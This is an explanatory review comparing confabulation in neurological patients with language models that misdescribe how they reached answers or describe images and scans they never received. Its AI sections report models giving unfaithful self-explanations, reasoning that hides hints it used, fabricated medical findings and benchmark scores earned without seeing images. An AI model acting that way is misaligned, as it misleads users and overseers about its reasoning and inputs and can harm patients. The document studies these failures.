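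Confabulating patients in hospital who are asked about the previous day often say they went to work or had dinner at home. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest this happens because the patients mistake a habit, which has no particular date, for a single event. In an experiment by their group, participants studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once, but other amnesic patients did not.

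A sharper dispute concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that the brain needs to form new memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that confabulation requires at least part of it to be intact, and that people who lose it completely on both sides have amnesia without confabulation. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal damage. Schnider replies that patients can confabulate with severe, even maximal, hippocampal damage, and cites the lawyer with the inflamed brain who searched for her court files. Dalla Barba and La Corte also cite her case, but point out that the inflammation was only mild on the right. TA had damage on the right side, which their theory allows. They acknowledge that a confabulating patient with proven destruction of both hippocampi would refute it.

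Lesion studies give some support to the idea that confabulation needs more than amnesia. *Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* used scans of 1,000 people to find which brain regions normally communicate with 25 sites where damage had caused spontaneous confabulation. All 25 sites were connected to the mammillary bodies, two small structures in the brain's memory circuit. They also had stronger connections to the orbitofrontal cortex than 53 sites where damage had caused amnesia. This fits Schnider's emphasis on the orbitofrontal cortex, though it does not show what that area does.

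Theorists may disagree partly because they are explaining different patients, and there may be no single theory of all confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* associates strategic retrieval mainly with provoked confabulations, and the displacement of real memories in time mainly with spontaneous ones. Schnider also regards the displacement account as compatible with reality filtering.

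### Why a paralysed patient may say that her arm moves

Theories of anosognosia have to explain why patients keep a belief despite constant evidence against it. A patient who misremembers last Christmas may never encounter evidence against the memory, but a patient who believes her paralyzed left arm works will fail whenever she tries to use it.

One explanation starts from how the brain controls movement. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what the movement will feel like. It then compares the prediction with signals from the arm. If the arm is paralysed, the two should conflict, and the person should notice the problem.

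This comparison could fail in more than one way. Langer and Bogousslavsky explain that the neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that a patient who never tries to move forms no expectation of movement, so nothing contradicts her belief. Other researchers think the patient does form the expectation, but damage prevents her brain from detecting the conflict, so she experiences the movement she intended. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that favours the second view. Patients had the illusion of moving a paralysed arm when they planned to move it themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it.

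Failed comparison explains well why a patient might say "I just moved my arm". It explains less well why she still believes she can move it after her doctor has told her about the paralysis and she has had several falls, because that evidence doesn't have to come from her arm.

Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, looked for brain damage that could explain both problems. They studied 174 people with severe weakness or paralysis of the left arm after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Ninety-five were unaware of the paralysis and acknowledged it only after an examiner demonstrated it, or not even then. The other 79 mentioned it on their own or when asked a general question about their complaints.

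Two researchers who did not know which patients were unaware traced the damage on each brain scan. Software then estimated which of the brain's long nerve pathways the damage had probably cut. The analysis allowed for differences in age, education, memory, lesion size, time since the stroke, severity of weakness, and neglect. Neglect is a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left, and often accompanies paralysis on that side.

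Unawareness went with damage to three networks. The premotor loop helps to prepare and monitor movements. The limbic system deals with emotion and memory, and takes part in thinking about oneself. The ventral attention network helps people to notice unexpected things that matter. To see which combination best explained who was unaware, Pacella and colleagues used the Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data:

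BF = P(data | model A) / P(data | model B).

A factor of 1 means the two models do equally well. The baseline model used only clinical and personal details. Adding damage to the insula, a region that earlier studies had emphasised, gave a factor of 1.22, while adding disconnection of the main attention pathway gave 571. The best model included four disconnected pathways and three damaged regions, and no single network fully explained unawareness.

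This is good evidence that more than movement monitoring is involved, because it comes from a large sample and a comparison group with similar paralysis. But it doesn't show that every unaware patient has damage to all three networks. The group could show a link with all three even if some patients were unaware because of one network and others because of another. Pacella and colleagues also estimated the disconnections from the position of the damage rather than measuring them directly. They studied only strokes on the right side of the brain, so their results cannot explain unawareness after strokes on the left.

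The two-factor theory of delusion holds that one fault gives the patient an odd idea or experience and another prevents her from rejecting it. In Capgras syndrome, the missing feeling of familiarity would suggest that someone close to the patient is an impostor. In patients who deny paralysis, a false sense of having moved an arm could suggest that it works. Someone with only the first fault might feel the arm move, see that it hadn't, and conclude that the feeling was wrong. This would explain why many people with similar damage have no delusion.

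Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a woman with paralysis on her left side who, after repeated confrontation, told her doctor, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." Very soon afterwards, she was asked whether she believed it and said no. She had followed the argument well enough to state its conclusion, but she kept her own belief. Langer and Bogousslavsky also describe a study in which patients tried to work out a target word from clues. Those with anosognosia held on to wrong answers that new clues contradicted, although the words had nothing to do with paralysis.

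That result supports the view that these patients have a general difficulty giving up an idea. But Langer and Bogousslavsky note that naming the difficulty does not explain it, and they ask what process makes a hypothesis hard to reject. One suggestion is that the left half of the brain keeps beliefs consistent while the right half detects large discrepancies, so damage to the right half leaves old beliefs unchallenged. This idea draws heavily on research on split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves.

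Kirsch and colleagues tried to find the point at which revision fails. They tested 26 patients with paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 of whom were unaware of the paralysis. Each patient rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves or cutting a steak. They then had up to a minute to try it, rated how well they had done, and immediately predicted how well they could do it now. Each patient did this once with the objects to their left and once with them to their right.

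As expected, the unaware patients began with much higher ratings than the others. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, whichever side the objects were on. In the final prediction, most stayed close to the failure they had just reported if the objects had been on the right, but raised their predictions again if the objects had been on the left. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because the prediction came immediately after the rating.

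Kirsch and colleagues described this with a standard rule for revising beliefs:

new belief = old belief + w × (observed result − old belief).

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the new evidence counts. Suppose a patient first predicts a rating of 8 and then gives her attempt a 0. If w is 1, her new prediction is 0. If w is 0.25, it is 6, and she is almost as optimistic as before. In one version of the model, w depended on how confident patients said they were. In another, it fell as their neglect became more severe. The version based on neglect matched patients' actual predictions more closely for objects on the left.

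If this is right, many patients can detect a failed movement but have trouble drawing a conclusion from it. Failed comparison would then be at most part of the explanation. The evidence is thin, though, because the contrast between left and right rests on the 11 unaware patients and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Neglect cannot be the whole cause either, since Langer and Bogousslavsky report that only about half of patients with anosognosia neglect one side of space.

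### Anton syndrome and selective unawareness

For denial of blindness, researchers have proposed several mechanisms but tested them much less. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) describes Anton's theory that vision is disconnected from speech, so the speech areas receive no visual input and often confabulate a response. Kwong Yew and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which patients have lost a "visual monitor" that normally relays what the eyes take in to the rest of the brain. They also list other possible explanations, including general confusion or memory loss, and false signals from a second visual pathway that bypasses the damaged cortex.

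Confusion is unlikely to explain why the patient in the case report denied his blindness, because he knew the date, where he was and who he was. A simple disconnection does not easily explain why he stopped denying it within a week, even though his sight had not improved. Either some connection had begun to work again or he had worked out in some other way that he was blind, but the case report does not establish which.

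Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex* that Anton syndrome requires disconnection of frontal and parietal regions that control attention, as well as damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. Unawareness of paralysis involved some of the same disconnection, but the damage was to regions specific to movement.

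*Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (2023) analysed 267 brain lesions that had caused blindness or weakness, some in people who were aware of the loss and some in people who were not. It used scans of 1,000 healthy people to work out which regions each lesion site was connected to. ReachMD reports that unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis had distinct networks, plus a shared one centred on the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are both associated with memory. Isaiah Kletenik, the study's corresponding author, told Medical Xpress (2023) that people need memory to recognise a deficit because they have to compare what they see now with what they could see before. A patient could therefore have trouble noticing a loss without being confused about the date or the place. Because the study inferred connections from healthy brains, it identifies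 likely regions but cannot show that this comparison failed in any patient.

Patients can be unaware of one disability while fully aware of another, which suggests that the shared network is not a single centre for self-awareness. A 76-year-old man described by Zukić and colleagues entered hospital with weakness on his left side and appeared to be aware of it. After a further stroke made him blind, he insisted that he could see. He asked someone to open a door that was already wide open, and gave a completely wrong description of his doctor.

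*Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) reviews five studies that examined the same patients for unawareness of paralysis and for unawareness of neglect or visual loss. One study assessed 57 people soon after a right-hemisphere stroke. Ten were unaware of their neglect but knew about their weakness, and the reverse was true of two. In another study, 12 of 36 patients were unaware of their paralysis, and 28 of 32 were unaware of a visual defect.

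The two patients who noticed their neglect but not their paralysis suggest that neglect is not simply harder to notice than a paralysed arm. If it were, everyone who missed the paralysis would miss the neglect as well. Two patients are limited evidence, however. Gainotti draws a different conclusion from the higher rates of unawareness for neglect. He suggests that because language depends mainly on the left half of the brain, the right half works more automatically and less consciously, so people are less likely to notice when its functions fail. He also allows that some patients may overlook a paralysed arm merely because it lies on the side they neglect.

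### Common ground and the dispute over motivation

Most of these theories propose that a failure of checking, comparing or revising accompanies the original deficit, but they differ on when that failure occurs. Reality filtering fails before a memory reaches awareness, strategic retrieval fails as the patient considers the memory, and belief revision fails after the patient has seen the evidence. The theories need not exclude one another, and Langer and Bogousslavsky conclude that each theory of anosognosia explains only some of the observations.

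Dalla Barba and La Corte reject the idea of a failed check, but they agree that memory loss alone is not enough to cause confabulation. In their model, it also depends on a partly intact hippocampus, which keeps turning distorted information into apparent memories. This model and Anton's suggestion about the speech areas both resemble the AI systems described earlier, in which the component that writes the answer runs normally on missing or faulty input.

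Researchers still disagree most about the role of motivation. From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Edwin Weinstein and the psychologist Robert Kahn argued that patients deny a disability to protect themselves from distress. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* reports that they asked relatives and close associates what stroke patients had been like before. Those who were unaware of their paralysis had more often coped with problems by denying them. This suggests that motivation plays a part, but people who have just watched someone deny being paralysed may find it easy to remember earlier denials.

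The side of the brain damaged by a stroke matters more than this theory would predict. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite rates of unawareness of 28% to 85% after right-hemisphere strokes and 0% to 17% after left-hemisphere ones, yet losing the use of the right arm is at least as upsetting for most people as losing the use of the left. Left-hemisphere strokes often impair language, so interviews may miss some unaware patients, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Unawareness is also imperfect protection, since one study found depression equally common in aware and unaware patients.

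Some studies of memory confabulation have found that patients tend to describe their situation as better than it is, which suggests wishful thinking. Dalla Barba and La Corte accept this but point out that other confabulations are unpleasant. Liverani and colleagues tested whether pleasant material gets past the reality filter more easily. In their 19 healthy volunteers, the brain signal associated with filtering was the same for pleasant and neutral pictures. This is evidence against the idea that good feelings weaken the filter, although looking at an attractive landscape is very different from wishing you were not in hospital.

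Motivation might also influence what a patient believes without causing the failure to correct it. Schnider allows that a wish to fill gaps may explain the content of some false ideas, while a failed filter explains why patients act on them. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a similar position on anosognosia, in which brain damage weakens realistic thinking and lets wishes prevail. This would explain both Weinstein and Kahn's interviews and the difference between the two sides of the brain. Direct tests have been scarce. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) could cite only a handful of earlier case studies on the subject when they set out to induce positive and negative emotions in unaware patients under controlled conditions in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*.

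## Explanations given by a part that did not do the work

Anton's idea that damage had cut his blind patient's speech off from her vision is hard to test, because a stroke rarely severs only one connection. Split-brain patients allow a better test. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons had disconnected the two halves of their brains by cutting the corpus callosum. Researchers could therefore control what the speaking half saw.

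### Split-brain patients and the interpreter

Each hemisphere of the brain receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. An experimenter can show a picture to one hemisphere alone by flashing it to one side too briefly for the eyes to move.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known of these experiments, by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues. They showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He chose a chicken with his right hand, to go with the claw, and a shovel with his left, to go with the snow.

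The experimenter then asked him why he had chosen each card. His left hemisphere had to produce the answer, and it had received the picture of the claw but not the picture of the snow. He said it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He gave this explanation rather than saying that he didn't know why he had picked the shovel.

Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that fits a person's actions into a story that makes sense to them. The interpreter depends on inference as well as language. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a test in which patients whose left hemisphere received a picture of a saucepan and then one of water could infer boiling water. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* extends the idea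 to anosognosia, suggesting that damage to the right hemisphere can disconnect it from the interpreter. This would help explain why unawareness of paralysis mostly follows right-hemisphere strokes. It fits less well with Kirsch and colleagues' finding that most of their patients could report that they had just failed at a two-handed task.

The hypothesis assumes that the speaking hemisphere lacked the relevant information, but later work has complicated that assumption. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of a split-brain patient called DDC, cites growing evidence that such patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their field of view. When DDC compared shapes on opposite sides, his automatic processing seemed split but his deliberate processing seemed unified. The shovel experiment may well survive this criticism, because a patient could know that a picture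 appeared on the left without knowing that it showed snow. But researchers need to measure what the speaking hemisphere knows in each patient, because they can't infer it from the surgery alone.

The shovel story may also not need a dedicated interpreter. The patient could see his hand pointing at a shovel, and someone had asked him to explain it. A bystander who knew about the claw might have guessed the same reason. Oddly, though, the patient offered his guess as if he knew, and saying that the left hemisphere has an interpreter does not explain why he did not notice he was guessing.

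### Healthy people do it too

People with intact brains also give reasons that cannot be right. In a study reported by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they talked instead about nonexistent differences between the stockings.

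In a choice-blindness experiment, the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues had participants choose between faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had turned down.

Wu repeated this with 50 people who chose the better of two AI-written answers, a common way to collect training data for language models. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised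 it as specific and accurate.

Some participants may have assessed the text in front of them, since they had no strong preference to remember and could no longer see both answers. In other cases, people who reported no swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so some memory of it had survived. None of these people had had connections in their brains cut, so a false explanation is weak evidence of a disconnection, even in humans.

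### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models can also do a task one way and describe doing it another way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to trace the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers looked for features, patterns in the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that correspond to recognisable ideas. They then worked out which features influenced which others.

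When Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, two paths ran in parallel. In the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The exact path dealt only with the last digit, and its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 favoured answers ending in 5. Neither path was enough alone, because many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. Together they pick out 95, since the next candidate, 85, is too far from 92.

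When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude said that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method schools teach. This explanation is partly accurate, because the exact path did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no step that carried a 1 into the tens column, and the 9 in 95 came from the rough estimate instead.

The evidence for the last-digit path is strong, because the researchers could change the answer by interfering with that path. In one test, Claude had to do the same kind of addition to complete the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. It is less certain that Claude does not carry, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation,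 even for short prompts.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carrying in a different model, Olmo-3-7B. Probes, simple classifiers that test whether activations contain particular information, could detect the carries. But when Dalton tried to alter the carries inside the model, one technique changed the answer as expected in at most 12.5% of cases, and another never did. Either the model represented the carries without using them to compute its answer, or the interventions missed the place where it used them.

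Claude described its method after giving the answer, so the description could not have helped produce that answer. A model that writes out its steps before answering can use them. After its final stage of training, Olmo scored 6.2 percentage points higher when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. Blocking its access to the statements about carrying also disturbed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did.

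Even when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, compares such reasoning to Gazzaniga's interpreter and cites a study that put hints in questions. When models used a hint, their reasoning disclosed it in well under 20% of cases, much as the people who compared stockings never mentioned position.

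### Words placed in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's account of its own output ever depends on what happened inside it. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

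It could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" did not fit. To check, Lindsey built a concept vector for "bread" by taking the activations that the word produced and subtracting the average for many other words. Lindsey then added the vector to Claude's activations for the sentence it had read before the forced reply:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector.

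The text of the conversation was identical, but Claude now accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a bizarre reason why the word had come to mind. It then backed away from that reason. With another word, it gave a more plausible reason and stuck to it.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the matching concept made Claude disown the forced word less often, but inserting a random concept did not have the same effect. There was also no similar drop when Lindsey inserted the matching concept after the forced word, while Claude was processing the question about it.

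This is good evidence that Claude's answer depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, and not just on the visible text. The patient with the shovel had no comparable access to the reason for his choice. But this evidence covers only Claude's judgement about whether it had meant the word, and the reasons it gave were still invented. Lindsey also describes these abilities as highly unreliable, and the experiment relied on inserting concepts into the model, which never happens in ordinary use.

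Some models seem to depend much more on the text. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred an answer they had in fact rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 51.7% of the time when its first reply had stated a choice without reasons. It had apparently been catching the error by comparing the claim with its own written reasons.

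*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a further doubt about a related experiment, in which Lindsey asked models whether someone had inserted a thought into their activations. Opus 4.1 detected and named the thought about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told a model to be obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, often reported an inserted thought there too, though nobody had touched its activations. It may have detected that something was odd without knowing anything specific about its internal state. Singh and colleagues did not test the forced-word experiment, where the effect of timing is harder to explain this way. But that result doesn't require much self-knowledge either. Lindsey suggests that a narrow mechanism for comparing an output with the model's earlier prediction could produce it.

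### A search for self-knowledge in open models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged self-access, meaning knowledge of a model's own workings that an outsider would lack. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned:

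direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better and calculated a second preference from its answers. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should predict its own direct preferences better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. The researchers found no such advantage. They got the same result when models chose between possible next words, even in nonsense text that had no right answer. The models did well on the grammar questions by both measures, so they had not simply misunderstood them.

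*Looking Inward* (2024) reported that some models had privileged access to facts about themselves, because they predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Song and colleagues object that two models may differ in many ways, and that a model will always resemble itself most. Their comparison between nearly identical models is fairer, though they accept that larger, closed models might give a different result.

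Song and colleagues' findings are compatible with Lindsey's. Lindsey asked about a word in the same conversation, where the model could still draw on its earlier activations. Song and colleagues calculated the probabilities in one run and asked the question in another, so a model could not draw on the original calculation, although rereading the sentences might produce a similar one. A model could therefore have some access to what it had been about to say a moment earlier, yet describe its own grammatical preferences no better than a nearly identical model could describe them.

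### Zhang's "computational split-brain"

In the addition example, the answer was right and the explanation was wrong. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes the reverse. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when it is −0.79. But when asked how to compare decimals, it explained the procedure correctly and got the same pair right as an example. Zhang calls the problem "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that it follows from how language models are built and trained.

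According to Zhang, a model's representation of a token blends all the contexts it appears in, so "9.11" stays associated with a date. The layers that must produce a calculation's result cannot do exact arithmetic and store patterns instead. Finally, the model learns descriptions of multiplication and worked multiplications as two kinds of text to predict, so nothing makes it follow the description when it multiplies.

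To support the last point, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a short example in words. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, the representations of the instructions clustered well away from those of the equations and examples. But instructions also differ from equations in wording, length and purpose, so their representations would probably differ even if one mechanism handled both. Better evidence would come from disabling the supposed instruction pathway and showing that the model could still calculate.

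The claim that exact arithmetic is impossible is weaker still. Integer multiplication is in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, but Zhang mistakenly places it outside. This removes one argument that a language model can't learn to multiply, though it doesn't prove that one will. Claude's addition also shows that a model can store patterns without memorising whole sums. Its feature for 6 + 9 helped with astronomical tables and journal citations as well as ordinary addition.

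Zhang expected the failures to persist as models grew, but excluded models that use tools or write out their reasoning, treating these methods as workarounds. Models that write out their reasoning now do advanced mathematics, so the argument is of little use for judging what current systems can do. Dalton's results also suggest that a procedure can guide a model's work once its steps are in the text. It remains true, more narrowly, that a model can explain a method correctly without having followed it.

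### A separate part, or an imitation of human explanations?

Anthropic suggests a simpler reason for Claude's false account of how it adds. Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, while learning to do arithmetic through training that rewarded right answers, and nothing required its explanations to match its method. A single network could produce both the sum and the account of carrying without a separate interpreter, because people usually give that account when asked how they added two numbers.

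*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a standard, which Lindsey quotes. A process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same effort. Claude's account of carrying the one does not meet this standard, and neither does the story about the chicken shed. Anyone who learned addition at school could have given Claude's account without looking inside the model.

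A model can even explain a choice that no part of it has made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to choose secretly from ten options. The model was in the same state in every run, yet its later answers were spread across the ten options, so it had not made a hidden choice. Once it had named an option, its explanations matched that option. Unlike the patient, whose right hemisphere had picked the shovel for a reason, the model had no earlier reason that its explanation could misstate.

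Other experiments suggest that training can make self-reports more accurate. Lindsey describes one in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each attribute of an option. The model could then report the weights accurately, and further training improved its reports. Because the weights were random, the model could not have copied them from human explanations, but Singh and colleagues note that it may have been recalling stored facts about itself rather than observing its decisions as it made them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites another study, in which a small amount of extra training enabled models to detect inserted concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. If so little training is enough, a poor self-report does not show that the model could not access the information.

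An inaccurate explanation is evidence that the explanation did not depend on the step it describes, but not evidence that a separate part of the brain or AI system produced it. For split-brain patients, the evidence of separation comes from the surgery and from tests of what information each hemisphere has. For a composite AI system, engineers can see the separation in the design. If a language model explains why an image encoder overlooked a fracture, it has received the encoder's vectors but no record of how the encoder produced them, so its explanation is a reconstruction even if it is right.

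Researchers could change the method a language model uses to add two numbers while keeping its answer the same, then ask it again how it got the answer. If Claude still said that it carried the 1, its description would not depend on how it had done the sum.

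## Claims about images never received and tools that never ran

In a missing-input test, a tester refers to an image, file or tool that the model does not have and records whether the reply mentions that it is missing. If the reply describes an image anyway, the tester knows that the description has no basis, however plausible, because the tester did not attach one. This makes missing images easier to study than how a model adds two numbers, where researchers can see only part of the calculation.

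Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University published a set of these tests in March 2026. They use the word "mirage" for a reply that describes a nonexistent image without expressing doubt or treating the image as hypothetical. They reserve "hallucination" for unfounded details within a genuine task, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in the description of a real photograph. The two errors call for different checks. If a model puts a fracture on the wrong rib, a radiologist can find the mistake by looking at the X-ray. When GPT-5 reported clear lungs with no X-ray attached, a radiologist would first have had to discover that the X-ray was missing.

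### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 from 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that range from medical scans to paintings and circuit diagrams. They sent each question to the models with no image and no other instructions. Where a question also made sense on its own, such as what phase the moon is in, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty:

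mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention a missing image or express uncertainty.

The models, which included GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Many of the invented details were precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and a crowd as exactly 98 people. Asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, and each listed features that such tissue would have. When three models were asked to identify an object in the sky, one said Saturn, another said Mars and the third said the Moon.

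The examples leave little doubt that the behaviour is common, but the rates are approximate. A reply that invents a fracture but adds "probably" counts as uncertain, which lowers the mirage rate, while a general answer that never claims to describe an image raises it. GPT-5 also graded its own replies. With 200 questions, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences between models mean little.

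The wording of the request made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as testers often do, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. This instruction normally improves accuracy when there is an image, but without one it seems mainly to have signaled to the models that an image existed.

A line stating that the request had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Asadi and colleagues sent their questions through an API, the interface that developers' programs usually use to reach a model. In the chat apps, the models detected missing images more often, perhaps because the companies had added safeguards. When the request mentioned an attachment, however, the rates in the apps were similar to those in the API.

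A model that receives this line is given false information as well as no image, so the result partly measures how much it relies on the text of the request. This could still realistically happen in a composite system. A program could count the user's files, write the number into the request and then fail to upload them, leaving the reporting component with a false count and no images.

### Diagnoses from scans that did not exist

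In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image that didn't exist and give a final diagnosis. The supposed image was a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a tissue slide or a photograph of a mole. Every request falsely stated that there was one attachment. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed.

"Normal" and replies that gave no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases, taken together, outnumbered both. The common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If someone's photograph of a mole failed to upload, the model could therefore tell them they had skin cancer.

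*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that this bias arises because images tend to be included in training collections for being noteworthy. A scan with a tumour is more likely to appear in a textbook or a published case than a normal scan, so a model that invents a typical scan may invent an abnormal one. The model's inventions would then differ from those of the hospital patients who say they spent yesterday at work, since the patients tend to fall back on routine.

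The wording of the request could also have contributed to the bias. A person who presents "my" scan and asks for a final diagnosis seems to expect one. Repeating the experiment with a scan from a routine check-up, and asking only whether it was normal, would show how much the wording mattered. The experiment tested only one model, so others may have a weaker bias or none.

### Why training may not prevent it

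*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also offers a mathematical account of how mirages could arise. During training, a model incurs a penalty, called the loss, when it gives a low probability to the correct answer. Let L(best) be the lowest average loss that any version of the model can reach, and L(text) the lowest that a version can reach while ignoring every image. Ignoring images costs little if

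L(text) − L(best) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number.

Suppose most training questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow". A model that uses the photographs will do slightly better than one that always says "yellow", but the difference in loss may be tiny, and more training on similar questions would do little to separate the two. If the photograph is missing, the model that ignores images will still answer "yellow".

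This argument shows that a model could ignore images and still do well in training, but not that current models do. Many of them answer far more questions correctly when they can see the images. A second part of the argument applies even to models that use images well. Standard training data contain no examples in which the image is missing or belongs to a different question, so training never rewards the model for noticing either problem. A model could therefore read X-rays well and still have learned nothing about what to do when one is missing.

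### Right answers without the image

A model can also answer a question correctly without the image it refers to. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues gave models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed. They then calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

MicroVQA, for example, is a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images. With the images it got 61.5% right, so its mirage score was 43.8 / 61.5, or about 71%. Across the six tests, the four models that Asadi and colleagues examined had average mirage scores of 70% to 80%.

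The mirage score is not corrected for lucky guesses. If every MicroVQA question had five options, random guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's results would lower its score to about 57%. Guessing inflates the score more on yes-or-no questions. A model that gets 75% right with images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy that images provided, which means that every mirage score was above 50%. Some of their own counts do not fit this claim. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the MicroVQA questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, which gives a score of about 47%. The counts may come from a different run, but they suggest that the claim does not hold for every model and test.

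Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They removed the X-rays from both the training and test questions. On test questions that were not public, the model did better than the leading systems that can process images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-ray findings, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

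The model had learned to do well on the test without learning to read X-rays. From 100,000 examples, it could learn which kinds of answer tend to be right and exploit patterns in how the wrong options were worded. None of this would help a patient who needs to know whether their lung has collapsed. The result is good evidence that a model can score high on ReXVQA without seeing the images, and that a convincing description of an X-ray does not show that a model examined one.

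The mirage score is weaker evidence about fabrication, which is a separate problem, because it counts only whether the chosen option is right. If a question gives away its own answer, a model could honestly reply that no image has arrived but that the wording points to option C. A model that claimed to have seen the evidence for option C would be fabricating, but it would get the same score. The Phantom-0 rate depends on whether the model discloses that the image is missing, and no answer there can be correct because there is no image for it to match.

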